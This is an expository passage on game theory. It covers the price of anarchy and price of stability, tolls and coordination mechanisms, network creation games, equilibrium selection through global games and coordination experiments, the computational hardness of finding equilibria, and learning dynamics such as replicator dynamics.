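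### Who could bring players to the best equilibrium

A protocol's default settings, or an authority that suggests routes without enforcing them, can bring players to a good equilibrium, but someone first has to find that equilibrium. Anshelevich and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether a game with shared link prices has an equilibrium at or below a given cost. However, if players start from the optimal network and switch one at a time whenever they can save money, the potential falls with every switch, so they end at an equilibrium that costs at most Hₙ times the optimum. The optimal network may also be hard to find, but for undirected networks with a common endpoint, fast algorithms can find one that costs at most 1.39 times the optimum. Starting from that network leads to an equilibrium that costs at most 1.39 · Hₙ times the optimum, though the number of switches can grow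 exponentially with the number of players.

The starting point matters because switching one at a time can't lead players out of a bad equilibrium. In the game with links priced 1 + ε and n, players who start on the expensive link stay there, although moving together would cut each player's payment from 1 to (1 + ε)/n. Freeman and colleagues cite work showing that the PoA of undirected networks falls from order n to order log n if one counts only equilibria that no group of players would jointly abandon. They also report that if players join an empty network one by one, each choosing the cheapest route available, and then keep switching until nobody can gain by it, their total cost is at most the optimum times a power of log n.

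Christodoulou and Koutsoupias consider a trusted mediator who chooses the best correlated equilibrium and advises each player in private. The result can be better than any Nash equilibrium. Suppose two players can each yield or insist. They get 6 each if both yield and nothing if both insist. If only one insists, that player gets 7 and the other gets 2. In the best Nash equilibrium, each player yields with probability 2/3, for an expected total of 9.33. A mediator could tell both to yield half the time, and otherwise choose one at random to insist. A player told to yield doesn't know what the other was told and expects 4.67 from either action, so has no reason to disobey. The expected total is then 10.5, and the optimum is 12.

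Advice of this kind works only if players expect one another to follow it. The next section describes experiments that test which equilibrium people reach.

### Rules that remove good equilibria

A designer who cannot choose the equilibrium may still be able to change the rules so that every equilibrium is acceptable. *Coordination Mechanisms*, by Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Nanavati, studies rules that the designer fixes before knowing which players will take part. When each player chooses one of m identical machines to run a job, the expected finishing time of the last job at the worst equilibrium was of order log m/log log m times the optimum. Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Nanavati reduce this ratio to 4/3 − 1/(3m) by choosing the order in which each machine processes its jobs.

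One of their rules, for two machines, has the first machine process its shortest jobs first and the second its longest jobs first. With up to three jobs, every equilibrium under this rule is optimal. But the earlier example had four jobs, of sizes 2, 2, 1 and 1. When each job's cost was the total load on its machine, one equilibrium had a largest load of 4 and another had the optimal 3. Under the new rule, both small jobs choose the first machine and one large job chooses the second. The other large job finishes at time 4 on either machine, so no equilibrium has a largest load of 3, and the PoS for these four jobs rises from 1 to 4/3.

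Chandan, Paccagnan and Marden (2021), in *The Unintended Consequences of Minimizing the Price of Anarchy in Congestion Games*, prove that this conflict is general for tolls in congestion games. They consider tolls that depend only on a resource's cost function and number of users, and they exclude toll payments from the social cost. If costs are convex and never fall as use rises, the tolls that minimise the PoA of a class of games raise its PoS to the same value.

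| Tolls, affine costs | PoS | PoA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.58 | 2.5 |
| Tolls that minimise the PoA | 2.01 | 2.01 |
| Tolls equal to the delay a user adds for others | 1 | 3 |

The tolls in the last row make the potential equal to the social cost, so the optimum is always an equilibrium, but they can also create bad equilibria. An example is the three-player game with resources g and h from the section on congestion games, with the cost of each h doubled. Without tolls, the optimum is the only pure equilibrium, and each player has a delay of 3. With tolls, each of k users of a g has a combined delay and toll of 2k − 1, and each of k users of an h has twice that. If all players take their second option, each uses one g alone and shares two h's with one other player, for a total of 1 + 6 + 6 = 13. A player who switched back to the first option would face 10 as the third user of an h and 3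 as the second user of a g, which is also 13, so no player gains by switching. The tolls have added an equilibrium with a total delay of 27, compared with 9 at the optimum.

The toll in the last row is the best choice if a trusted adviser can guide the players, but it has the weakest guarantee if no one can. For affine costs, Chandan and colleagues show that some tolls improve both ratios, so having no tolls is never the best compromise. *Multiagent Maximum Coverage Problems* (2017) finds a similar trade-off when agents choose which items to cover, and overcomes it by giving them one more piece of information about the whole system. At least part of the trade-off therefore comes from requiring rules to rely on local information.

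### Players who buy their own links

In a network creation game, the players are the nodes of the network. Each can buy links to any other players at a price α per link. The buyer pays the full price, but everyone can use the link for free. In the original version, introduced by Fabrikant and colleagues in 2003, a player's cost is

α · (number of links bought) + sum of the distances to all other players,

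where distance is the number of links on the shortest route. In the max-distance version, only the distance to the farthest player counts.

In a star, one central player buys a link to each of the others. Any two outer players are 2 apart, so in the sum version a link between them would save each of them 1, but only one of them would pay its price, α. If α is between 1 and 2, nobody buys the link even though it would lower the total cost. With ten players and α = 1.5, the star costs 175.5, while linking every pair would cost 157.5. From α = 2 up, the star is the optimum, so the PoS is 1 and any loss comes from players settling on worse networks.

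Researchers long believed that this loss was limited as well. The constant price of anarchy conjecture, the subject of *On the Constant Price of Anarchy Conjecture* (2018), is that some fixed number bounds the PoA for all α and any number of players. Equilibria that are trees, or networks without closed loops, have a bounded PoA, so one approach is to find the prices at which every equilibrium is a tree. *On the Tree Conjecture for the Network Creation Game* (2017) takes this approach for the sum version. For the max-distance version, *On Tree Equilibria in Max-Distance Network Creation Games* (2021) lowers the price above which all equilibria are known to be trees from 129 to 19, and shows that they cost at most 3 times the optimum.

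*The price of anarchy in the max-distance network creation game* (Schlegel, September 2026) proves that the PoA of the max-distance version is not constant at α = 1. It grows roughly like 2^√(log₂ n), which is faster than any power of log n but slower than any power of n. OpenAI's GPT Astra model found the proof, and Schlegel checked it.

The construction starts with words of k symbols in which neighbouring symbols differ. Two words are linked if one becomes the other by changing the last symbol, or by swapping the two symbols that alternate at the end of the word. Any two words are at most 2ᵏ − 1 steps apart, and words with no symbol in common are exactly that far apart. Schlegel then makes two copies of every word, links each copy only to words in the other set, and places a new player in the middle of each link. Each new player buys the two links beside it, and the players represented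 by words buy none. Every player is now at distance R = 2ᵏ⁺¹ from the player farthest away.

Buying shortcuts doesn't help a word player, because the alphabet is so large that some word shares no symbols with the player or any of its new neighbours. If the player buys t links, some such word is at least R − 2 from each new neighbour, and so at least R − 1 from the player. The player's cost is then at least t + R − 1, which is no improvement on R. A similar argument covers the players who own two links.

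In a star, nobody is more than 2 away from anyone else, so a large R makes the equilibrium expensive. But R increases very slowly with the number of players:

| Symbols per word | Players | Distance to the farthest player | Cost relative to a star |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59,280 | 8 | 3.3 |
| 3 | about 120 million | 16 | 6.0 |
| 4 | about 1.3 trillion | 32 | 11.3 |

The star is both the optimum and an equilibrium at this price, so the whole loss comes from reaching a worse equilibrium. As in the worst congestion games, that worse equilibrium depends on players being indifferent. A word player could pay 1 for a link that brings the farthest player closer by 1. If α were slightly below 1, buying it would be profitable and the network would no longer be an equilibrium.

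The result therefore disproves a constant bound for all prices in the max-distance version, but leaves open at which other prices the PoA grows. The sum version has similar known ranges once its prices are divided by n:

| Price of a link | Max-distance version | Sum version |
|---|---|---|
| Low | constant PoA for α up to n^(−ε) | constant PoA for α up to n^(1−ε) |
| Middle | PoA at most 2^(O(√log n)), and not constant at α = 1 | PoA at most 2^(O(√log n)), with no example known to grow |
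| High | PoA at most 3 for α above 19 | constant PoA for α above 2n |

Here ε is any fixed positive number, and the constant increases as ε shrinks. In the max-distance version, for example, Schlegel's bound is 27 for prices up to 1/√n.

For the sum version, the conjecture is still open when α is close to proportional to n. Schlegel considers this the most important remaining question, but the new construction does not produce equilibria there. Players in the sum version care about their average distance to others, once costs are divided by n, so a link may be worth buying if it shortens the routes to many players, even if the farthest player stays as far away as before.

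## Why several equilibria make the outcome hard to predict

In Schlegel's network game, both a star and a network that costs several times as much are equilibria. The definition of equilibrium gives no reason to expect one more than the other. The price of stability and the price of anarchy therefore give a range of possible losses, and narrowing that range requires a theory of which equilibrium people will reach.

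### Beliefs that make themselves true

Two hunters each choose between stag and hare without talking to each other. Catching a stag takes both of them. The game is the same for both, and one hunter's payoffs in points are:

| | Other chooses stag | Other chooses hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 90 | 20 |
| **Hare** | 65 | 60 |

A hunter who expects the other to choose stag does best with stag, and one who expects hare does best with hare. Both pairs of matching choices are therefore equilibria, with totals of 180 and 120. The better one is also the optimum, so the PoS is 1 and the PoA is 1.5. (In a third equilibrium each hunter picks hare with probability 5/13 and expects about 63 points, which lies between the other two.)

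If both hunters expect hare, both choose hare and turn out to be right, and the same is true of stag. Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, point out that both sets of beliefs are logically coherent, fit everything known about the situation, and come true. The theory is therefore incomplete without an account of where the beliefs come from. Even a small difference in belief can change a hunter's choice. A hunter should choose stag if he puts the chance of the other choosing hare at 38 per cent, but hare if he puts it at 39 per cent.

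Game theorists have tried to rule out some equilibria with tests, such as whether an equilibrium survives occasional mistakes by the players. In *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*, Crawford (1991) explains why these tests don't help here. Each equilibrium in which the players' choices match is strict, meaning that a player who switches alone is worse off. If mistakes are rare enough, the same choice is still best, so both equilibria pass.

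### Focal points, payoff dominance and risk dominance

In 1960 Thomas Schelling proposed that people coordinate on a focal point, an equilibrium that stands out in a way they expect others to notice too. Two drivers approaching each other are equally safe whether both keep left or both keep right, so they rely on local custom to choose a side. To use this theory, a forecaster has to know about customs, names and past events, none of which appear in a payoff table.

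In 1988, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed two criteria for selecting an equilibrium from the payoffs alone. An equilibrium is payoff dominant if every player prefers it to the other equilibria. For the hunters, this is the equilibrium in which they all hunt stag. When players follow this criterion, they reach the best equilibrium, and the only remaining loss is the one the PoS measures. The criterion does not apply if players disagree about which equilibrium is best, as in the previous section's game of yielding and insisting, where each player wants the other to yield.

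Risk dominance compares what players lose by switching alone. A hunter who leaves the stag equilibrium loses 90 − 65 = 25 points, and one who leaves the hare equilibrium loses 60 − 20 = 40. The hare equilibrium is risk dominant because leaving it loses more. In a symmetric game with two players and two actions, the risk-dominant action is the one with the higher average payoff when the other player is equally likely to choose either action. Here stag averages 55 and hare 62.5. Harsanyi and Selten gave priority to payoff dominance when the two criteria conflict, so their theory predicts stag.

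The PoA and PoS over pure equilibria do not reflect this conflict. Suppose a hunter who chooses hare while the other chooses stag gets 25 points instead of 65. A hunter who leaves the stag equilibrium now loses 65 points, so stag becomes risk dominant. But nobody receives the changed payoff in a pure equilibrium or at the optimum, so the two ratios are still 1.5 and 1.

### How private noise can leave one equilibrium

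In a global game, each player sees the payoffs with a small private error. *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (Carlsson and van Damme, 1993) showed that this uncertainty can leave only one equilibrium in a game that would otherwise have several.

In Morris and Shin's example, two players each decide whether to invest. A player who doesn't invest gets 0. A player who does gets θ if the other also invests and θ − 1 if not. If both know that θ is between 0 and 1, there are two pure equilibria, and the one in which both invest is better.

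Now suppose that each player sees only a private estimate of θ, with a normally distributed error of standard deviation 0.1, and knows nothing else about θ. A player with an estimate below 0 will not invest, even if the other player is certain to. A player with an estimate just above 0 therefore faces an almost even chance that the other has an estimate below 0 and stays out. That risk is too great at such a low θ, and nobody with an estimate below about 0.15 should invest. Since both players can work this out, the same reasoning then rules out investing below 0.25, then 0.31, then 0.36, and so on towards ½.

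The argument also works downward from high estimates. A player with an estimate above 1 will invest whatever the other does, so investing is also best above 0.85, then above 0.75, and so on down to ½. The only strategy left is to invest when the estimate exceeds ½. A player whose estimate is exactly ½ thinks the other's is equally likely to be above or below it, and so expects ½ − ½ = 0 from investing.

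Smaller errors lengthen the chain of reasoning but leave the cutoff at ½, where investing also becomes risk dominant. Carlsson and van Damme proved that in games with two players and two actions, the players always end up at the risk-dominant equilibrium as the noise shrinks to zero. If the players know θ exactly, the PoS is 1 and the PoA is infinite, since the players get nothing in the worse equilibrium. With slight private noise, they reach the optimum when θ is above ½ but miss the whole gain when θ is between 0 and ½.

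Morris and Shin show that players don't need to reason through dozens of steps, which would be unreasonable to expect. In games of this kind with many identical players and two actions, they can reach the same answer by treating every possible share of others investing as equally likely and choosing the best action on that assumption. For games with more actions, Frankel, Morris and Pauzner prove in *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities* that vanishing noise still leaves one outcome if each player gains more from a higher action when others also choose higher ones. A more serious limitation in these games is that the surviving outcome can depend on the fine details of the noise, which a forecaster would rarely know.

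### How public information brings the others back

So far the players have had only private estimates. Suppose they also see a public forecast y of θ, such as an official announcement, and that the forecast's error has standard deviation τ. Let σ be the standard deviation of the error in each private estimate. Morris and Shin prove that there is a single equilibrium for every forecast only if

(σ²/τ⁴) · (σ² + τ²)/(σ² + 2τ²) ≤ 2π.

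With σ = 0.1 and τ = 0.2, the left side is about 3.5, so the equilibrium is unique. If the public forecast improves to τ = 0.1, the left side rises to about 67. For y = ½ there are now three equilibria of the same form, in which players invest if their best estimate of θ, combining both sources, exceeds a cutoff. The three cutoffs are almost 0, ½ and almost 1. Several equilibria are possible again because each player can infer from a precise forecast roughly what everyone else believes. A player with a low private estimate still expects the others' estimates to be close to the forecast, so each can again rely on the others to act together.

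Public information affects what players do even when it leaves only one equilibrium. With σ = 0.1 and τ = 0.2, players invest only if their best estimate of θ is above 0.82 when the forecast is ⅓, but the threshold falls to 0.18 when the forecast is ⅔. Two players with the same estimate can therefore behave differently because of what they think others have heard. Morris and Shin cite evidence by Chwe that advertisers pay a premium for the Super Bowl audience if a product's appeal depends on who else buys it. Super Bowl viewers know that many other people are watching the same advertisement.

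The theory therefore gives a definite prediction only in some circumstances. It is most convincing when people have good information of their own and little information in common. It is less useful after a widely reported announcement or a long shared history, because people then know much more about one another's expectations.

### Large groups, pairs and the same 13/7

The best-known evidence on which equilibrium people reach comes from van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Students at Texas A&M University repeatedly chose an effort from 1 to 7 without communicating. As Crawford reports the design, each was paid in dollars

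0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort) + 0.60.

After each round the students learned the lowest effort. If everyone chooses 7, each earns $1.30, and if everyone chooses 1, each earns $0.70. Any common effort is an equilibrium, since working harder alone costs money and achieves nothing, while working less lowers the minimum by more than it saves. A player who chooses 1 gets $0.70 whatever the others do, so no equilibrium can pay less, even if players randomise. The PoA is 1.30/0.70 = 13/7, or about 1.86, and the PoS is 1. (The experimenters added the $0.60 to avoid negative payments. Without it the PoA would be 7.)

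In groups of 14 to 16, the students began with widely different efforts, but within ten rounds 72 per cent had reached effort 1, the lowest level. The experimenters then made effort free, so that choosing 7 could never reduce a student's payoff, and by the fifth round 96 per cent of the students chose 7. When effort became costly again, 84 per cent reached effort 1 within five rounds. Some of the same students went on to play in pairs. With a fixed partner, 90 per cent reached effort 7 within seven rounds, although they had twice seen a large group fall to low effort. With a new partner in every round, there was no clear trend.

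Effort 7 is riskier in a larger group. If a player considers only efforts 7 and 1, and thinks that each of the others will independently choose 7 with probability p, then effort 7 is worth the risk in a group of n when pⁿ⁻¹, the probability that all the others choose 7, is at least ½. That requires p to be at least 50 per cent in a pair and about 95 per cent in a group of 15, so a player in the larger group can be very confident in each of the others and still be right to choose 1.

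*Strategic Uncertainty, Equilibrium Selection, and Coordination Failure in Average Opinion Games* (1991), by the same experimenters, tested a related game in which pay depended on the group's median effort instead of its lowest. Players in groups of nine earned more when the median was higher and lost money for choosing an effort far from it. Equilibrium payoffs again ranged from $0.70 to $1.30. According to Crawford, nearly every group settled within five or ten rounds on its first-round median, whatever that was. One person choosing a low effort barely changes the median, so the others have little reason to lower theirs.

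| Game | PoA | PoS | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest effort, 14–16 players | 1.86 | 1 | 72% at effort 1 within ten rounds |
| Lowest effort, fixed pairs | 1.86 | 1 | 90% at effort 7 within seven rounds |
| Lowest effort, 14–16 players, effort free | 2.5 | 1 | 96% at effort 7 by the fifth round |
| Median effort, nine players | 1.86 | 1 | the median of the first round |

The table gives the ratios over pure equilibria. Three of these games have the same ratios but quite different results. The game with free effort has the highest PoA, because everyone choosing 1 is still an equilibrium and pays $0.80 when $2.00 is possible, yet almost everyone in it chose the best action.

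Payoff dominance is a poor predictor of play in the large groups, and no theory based on payoffs alone can explain why groups playing the median game reached different equilibria. Crawford argues that players predict one another's behaviour from earlier rounds and adjust, so chance differences at the start can persist. The next section covers where such learning leads in general.

### What later experiments changed

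Coordination deteriorates well before groups reach 14 members. Knez and Camerer (1994) found an average final effort of about 4 in groups of three and 1.5 in groups of six. But some large groups kept up high efforts when Weber (2006) started with small groups that coordinated well and added members who had seen the group's history. In experiments by Riedl, Rohde and Strobel, players could choose whom to interact with. Groups of all sizes reached the best equilibrium because those who worked hard excluded those who did not until they changed their behaviour. Total welfare was 40 to 60 per cent higher than without that choice. Starmer and colleagues found that close-knit groups were very likely to reach better equilibria, mainly because of what their members expected of one another.

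Messages between players can also help. In stag hunts, a written message from one player to the other usually brought both to the better equilibrium. When players could send the same kind of message in a prisoner's dilemma, they mostly said they would cooperate but rarely did.

For stag hunts without communication, the fullest evidence is in Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*. They combined data on 970 participants in eight earlier experiments. Where hare was risk dominant, the share choosing stag by the eighth round ranged from 0 to 100 per cent between sessions. They then had 70 students play sixteen stag hunts at once, against a new partner in each of 15 rounds. Both choosing stag always paid 90 and both choosing hare always paid 60, but the other two payoffs varied. These are the four games in which a lone stag hunter got 20:

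| Payoff from hare if the other chooses stag | Highest chance of hare at which stag is still best | Chose stag, round 1 | Chose stag, round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 62% | 73% | 91% |
| 45 | 53% | 59% | 40% |
| 65 | 38% | 47% | 20% |
| 85 | 11% | 39% | 11% |

All four games have a PoA of 1.5 and a PoS of 1 over pure equilibria. Economists call the number in the second column the size of stag's basin of attraction, and stag is risk dominant if it exceeds 50 per cent. Risk dominance wrongly predicts stag in the second row, where most students ended up choosing hare. The size of the basin is a better predictor, since more students chose stag when it was larger, but much variation remains. In another of the sixteen games, with a basin of 57 per cent, more than 90 per cent chose stag in one session and fewer than 20 per cent in another.

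The setting also made a difference. When other students played only the game in the third row, the share choosing stag rose over time to a high level, although hare was risk dominant. Dal Bó and colleagues tested whether complexity explained the difference by trying a more complicated version with five actions, but it had little effect. Attitudes to risk do not seem to explain the results either. Paying the students in lottery tickets, which is meant to make them indifferent to risk, made no significant difference by the last round. People may differ in how much uncertainty about others they will accept. *Coordination and Cooperation* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2025) reports that those who choose stag are also more likely to cooperate in repeated games.

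Large groups whose result depends on the weakest member are at risk of a bad outcome, and a good equilibrium is more likely when its basin of attraction is larger. Neither fact is precise enough to predict what a particular group will do.

### Finding the best and worst equilibria

Even the range of equilibrium outcomes can be hard to work out. For two hunters, comparing four payoffs is enough. But Gilboa and Zemel showed in *Nash and Correlated Equilibria* that, in general, it is NP-hard to decide whether a game has a Nash equilibrium that gives every player at least some given amount, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP.

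*Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2002) proves this with a game built from a logical formula. The formula has n variables, each true or false, and a list of clauses such as "x or not y". Deciding whether some assignment of truth values satisfies every clause is NP-hard. Each of the game's two players names a literal (a variable or its negation), a variable, a clause, or an exit option.

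If both players exit, each gets 0. If only one exits, that player gets 1 and the other gets −2, so both exiting is always an equilibrium. Two players who name literals that do not contradict each other get 1 each. If an assignment satisfies the formula, there is a second kind of equilibrium, in which both players pick at random among the n literals that the assignment makes true, and each has an expected payoff of 1.

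The variables and clauses prevent players from cheating. A player who names a clause gets 2 if the other names a literal outside it, but only 2 − n if the literal belongs to it. If the other player picks at random from a satisfying assignment, at least one of the n literals belongs to the clause, and naming the clause earns at most

(1/n)(2 − n) + ((n − 1)/n) · 2 = 1,

which is no improvement. If the assignment leaves a clause unsatisfied, naming that clause earns 2 every time, so the assignment does not give an equilibrium. Naming a variable works in the same way and ensures that players do not leave any variable out.

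The highest possible total is 2 for every formula, so the PoS is 1 if the formula can be satisfied and infinite if it cannot. Anyone who could estimate the PoS even roughly could therefore tell whether the formula can be satisfied. A small change makes the worst equilibrium just as hard to find. If both players get 10 instead of 0 when both exit, that outcome becomes the optimum, and a satisfying assignment adds a worse equilibrium in which each gets 1. The PoA is then 10 if the formula can be satisfied and 1 if it cannot.

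It is also NP-hard to tell whether a game has more than one equilibrium, and so whether there is a selection problem. Allowing small errors does not make this easy. *Inapproximability of NP-Complete Variants of Nash Equilibrium* (2011) shows that deciding whether a game has two clearly different approximate equilibria is as hard as finding a small, fully connected group hidden in a large random network, which no known method does efficiently.

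Correlated equilibria are easier, because the conditions that define them are linear. Gilboa and Zemel show that the same questions take polynomial time if the input is the full payoff table. Every Nash equilibrium is also correlated, so the Nash equilibria all lie between the best and worst correlated equilibria. But with thirty drivers and two routes each, the table has more than a billion rows. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden prove that finding the best correlated equilibrium is NP-hard for most kinds of many-player game with a shorter description. Optimizing over coarse correlated equilibria is also hard if they have to arise from a short period of play. *Barriers to Welfare Maximization with No-Regret Learning* (2024) shows that it is NP-hard to come within any fixed factor of the best one that averages over at most n^(1−ε) rounds, where n is the number of actions and ε is any positive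 constant.

These results concern the hardest cases, and many games of practical interest are much easier. With many small drivers, for example, minimising the potential function finds an equilibrium efficiently, and all equilibria have the same total travel time. Where equilibria are hard to find, the case for payoff dominance is also weaker. Players in a large network cannot aim for an equilibrium that nobody can find, whereas two hunters can see that hunting stag is better for both.

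### Forecasting without a selection theory

A PoA bound for a whole class of games avoids both difficulties. It holds for every equilibrium, whatever the players believe, and nobody has to compute the equilibria of the particular game. If the PoS is close to the PoA, the bound is almost a prediction of the outcome's cost. A hundred drivers on Pigou's two roads take between 59.4 and 60 minutes on average in any pure equilibrium, so it hardly matters which one they reach. When a thousand players share the price of a link, an equilibrium can cost as little as the optimum or almost a thousand times as much, so the range is of little use for prediction.

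The bound also assumes that play is in equilibrium. It may not be at the start, and players can then earn less than they would in the worst equilibrium. In the first round of the stag hunt in the table's third row, 47 per cent of students chose stag. With random partners, that gives average earnings of about 58 points, compared with 60 in the worst equilibrium.

Whether a range of possible outcomes is too wide depends on the decision. Suppose a manager could supervise workers in the minimum-effort game and make all of them choose 7. If everyone would otherwise choose effort e, each earns 0.60 + 0.10e dollars, so supervision would raise earnings by between 0 and 60 cents per worker in each round. If it costs 70 cents per worker in each round, it is not worth buying in any equilibrium, and the manager does not need to predict which one the workers would reach. If it costs 20 cents, it is worth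 buying only if the workers would otherwise settle below effort 5. The bound of 13/7 is already exact, so a sharper bound could not settle that question, but knowing whether the group has two members or fifteen would help a good deal.

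## Whether learning players reach the worst equilibria

In the coordination experiments, players adjusted their choices from round to round, and their final choices depended on their initial ones. The same is true of any group that learns. The worst equilibria, which determine the price of anarchy, matter in practice only if some plausible starting point leads to them. In the games that attain the best-known bounds, hardly any plausible starting point does. In some other games, learning players do worse than in any equilibrium.

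The usual model for this question is replicator dynamics, which comes from evolutionary biology. Each player gives every action a probability and keeps shifting probability towards actions that cost less than its current average. If p is the probability of an action, c its expected cost and ĉ the player's average cost, then

dp/dt = p · (ĉ − c).

The no-regret algorithms that reduce the weights of costly actions follow this equation when their steps are very small. In a congestion game, these adjustments lower the expected potential until play stops changing.

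### Worst equilibria that repel learners

In a critique from Google DeepMind, Piliouras and colleagues prove that the equilibria in the standard 5/2 examples are unstable under learning of this kind. In the three-player example, the bad equilibrium is for everyone to choose their second option. If players 2 and 3 choose their first options with probabilities q₂ and q₃, player 1 expects a cost of 5 + q₂ from its second option and 5 − q₂ − 2q₃ from its first. These are equal only if both other players are certain to choose their second options. If each has even a 1 per cent chance of choosing its first, the costs are 5.01 and 4.97, and player 1 starts to move towards the optimum, which gives the others a stronger reason to do the same.

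The potential is 12 both in the bad equilibrium and after one player switches, but it falls to 10 after two switches and 6 after three. The bad equilibrium therefore has the game's highest potential, and players who start with any doubt move away from it. In the four-driver example by Awerbuch and colleagues, the bad equilibrium is more like a saddle point, with the optimum on one side and even more congested outcomes on the other. Simulated learners slow down near it and then turn towards the optimum. Piliouras and colleagues show that mixed equilibria of potential games are also saddle points, apart from exceptional cases.

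This instability comes from the indifference that Hill and colleagues found in every game with the largest ratio of its class. In the earlier variant with a ratio of 2.43, where each g costs 10 per cent more, nobody is indifferent and the bad equilibrium is stable, but few learners reach it. Player 1 prefers its second option only while q₂ + q₃ is below 1/21. When all three players start with the same probability of choosing their first option, they reach the bad equilibrium only if that probability is below 2.4 per cent.

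Bad equilibria are hard to reach in games close to the maximum ratio, but in other games they can attract a large share of learners.

### Averages over starting points

In *Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games via Computing Regions of Attraction*, Panageas and Piliouras (2014) use the average cost of the equilibria that learning reaches instead of the cost of the worst equilibrium. They weight each equilibrium's cost by the share of starting points from which learning leads to it, then divide the average by the optimal cost. This average price of anarchy always lies between the price of stability and the price of anarchy.

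An example from Piliouras and colleagues, with the actions renamed, can be worked out completely. Two players each choose G or H, and both always have the same cost:

| | Other chooses G | Other chooses H |
|---|---|---|
| **G** | 1 | 3 |
| **H** | 3 | 2 |

Both choosing G is the optimum and an equilibrium. Both choosing H is also an equilibrium, so over pure equilibria the PoS is 1 and the PoA is 2. Let x and y be the probabilities with which the two players choose H. The first player expects 1 + 2y from G and 3 − y from H, so H is cheaper only if y is above 2/3. Replicator dynamics become

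dx/dt = x(1 − x)(3y − 2) and dy/dt = y(1 − y)(3x − 2).

Dividing one equation by the other removes time, and integrating shows that x²(1 − x) / [y²(1 − y)] stays constant as the players learn. Between the starting points that lead to G and those that lead to H lies a curve of points that lead to the mixed equilibrium, x = y = 2/3. The constant is 1 there, so x²(1 − x) = y²(1 − y) all along the curve. Setting aside the line x = y, this simplifies to

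x + y = x² + xy + y².

If the right side is larger, both players end up at H. For example, starting probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 give 1.4 on the left and 1.51 on the right, so the players end up at H. Starting probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 give 1.2 on the left and 1.17 on the right, so they end up at G, even though one player started with a 0.9 probability of choosing H.

The area on the G side of the curve is (9 + 2√3π)/27, or 73.6 per cent of all starting points. The average cost per player is therefore 0.736 × 1 + 0.264 × 2 = 1.26. Since the optimum costs 1 per player, the average price of anarchy is also 1.26. If the worse equilibrium costs w instead of 2 and a mismatch costs w + 1, the price of anarchy is w, which can be arbitrarily large. But at least w/(w + 1) of starting points then lead to the optimum, so the average ratio is at most 2w/(w + 1), which is always below 2.

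Panageas and Piliouras find a similar improvement for equal jobs on identical machines when the social cost is the largest load. If there are as many jobs as machines, almost every starting point leads to one job per machine, so the average ratio is 1, while the PoA over mixed equilibria grows without limit.

Learning does not always favour the better equilibrium. Suppose two hunters get 5 each if both hunt stag and 2 each if both hunt hare. If they choose differently, the hare hunter gets 4 and the stag hunter gets nothing. Hunting stag is worthwhile only if the other hunter is at least two-thirds likely to do the same. With the same equations as before, 73.6 per cent of starting points now lead both to hunt hare, which is the worse equilibrium and the risk-dominant one. The average ratio is 1.79, compared with a PoA of 2.5.

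These figures treat all starting probabilities as equally likely because Panageas and Piliouras wanted to assume nothing about the players' beliefs. But people are more likely to start from some probabilities than others. In the stag hunts that Dal Bó and colleagues ran, even first-round choices depended on the payoffs. Weighting the average by observed first choices would give a better forecast but require an experiment for every game.

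### Positive costs with negative intercepts

Like the PoA, the average ratio depends on the zero point of the costs. Subtracting 0.99 from every cost in the table for G and H leaves 0.01, 1.01 and 2.01. This doesn't change how the players learn, so 26.4 per cent of starting points still lead to H. But the PoA rises from 2 to 101, and the average ratio rises from 1.26 to 27.4.

Both versions are congestion games with affine costs that are positive and increase with use. Each player takes two of four resources, and any pair of choices shares exactly one resource. In the original version, a resource can cost a lone user 0.25 and two users 0.75, 1.75 or 2.75 each, depending on the resource. A line through 0.25 for one user and 0.75 for two gives −0.25 for none, and the 5/2 bound excludes costs with a negative fixed part.

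Piliouras and colleagues argue that cost functions like this are common. For example, if a machine needs one second for its first task and two for each later one, because it has to cool down in between, it takes 2x − 1 seconds to finish x tasks. The classical bounds require every coefficient to be nonnegative, which is harder to satisfy for polynomials of higher degree, since a polynomial of degree d has d + 1 coefficients.

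Learning removes some of the resulting inefficiency. Suppose two jobs choose between two machines, and each job's cost is 0.01 if it has a machine to itself and 0.1 if it shares. Choosing at random is an equilibrium with 5.5 times the optimal cost, but learning leads to separate machines from almost every starting point, so the average ratio is 1. In the game with G and H, both pure equilibria attract learners, and because the optimal cost is close to zero, any other outcome looks very bad when measured as a ratio.

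None of this contradicts the 5/2 theorem. The criticism is strongest when an analyst fits a line to a narrow range of traffic and then quotes the bound. Driving a real road takes time even when it is empty, and a model that includes this measurement is less likely to produce a negative intercept.

### Players who make mistakes

Another way to exclude brittle equilibria is to let players make occasional mistakes. An outcome is stochastically stable if players still spend a noticeable share of their time there as mistakes become extremely rare. *The Price of Stochastic Anarchy*, by Chung, Ligett and colleagues, compares the worst such outcome with the optimum. In potential games, the stochastically stable outcomes are a subset of the Nash equilibria.

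Chung and colleagues study jobs whose running time depends on which machine they use. Suppose job 1 takes 0.01 on machine A and 1 on machine B, while job 2 takes 1 on A and 0.01 on B. If both jobs use their slow machines, each finishes at time 1. A job that switched alone would share its fast machine with the other job and finish at 1.01, so this is an equilibrium with 100 times the optimal cost. Reducing the 0.01 running times makes the ratio arbitrarily large. Yet they show that the price of stochastic anarchy is 2 with two jobs and two machines, and that it remains bounded with more jobs and machines.

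Such results depend on how players adapt and which mistakes they make. Suppose the jobs revise one at a time, in random order, and each moves to whichever machine is quicker given where the other job is. A single mistake can lead from either equilibrium to the other, so if all mistakes are equally likely, play spends about half its time in each. If mistakes that add more to a job's time are rarer, play spends far more time at the optimum, because leaving it by mistake adds 1.00 to a job's time, while leaving the bad equilibrium adds only 0.01.

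### Play that never settles

Some games have no pure equilibrium for players to reach. A game can be drawn as a graph, with an arrow from each outcome to every outcome that a single player can reach by switching and would prefer. A pure equilibrium has no outgoing arrow. A sink equilibrium is a set of outcomes that no arrow leaves, and within which play can circulate forever, moving from any outcome to any other. *Preference graphs* (Biggar and Shames, 2025) recounts that Goemans, Mirrokni and Vetta used this idea in 2005 to define the price of sinking, which compares the optimum with the average result of players switching in random order within the worst sink equilibrium.

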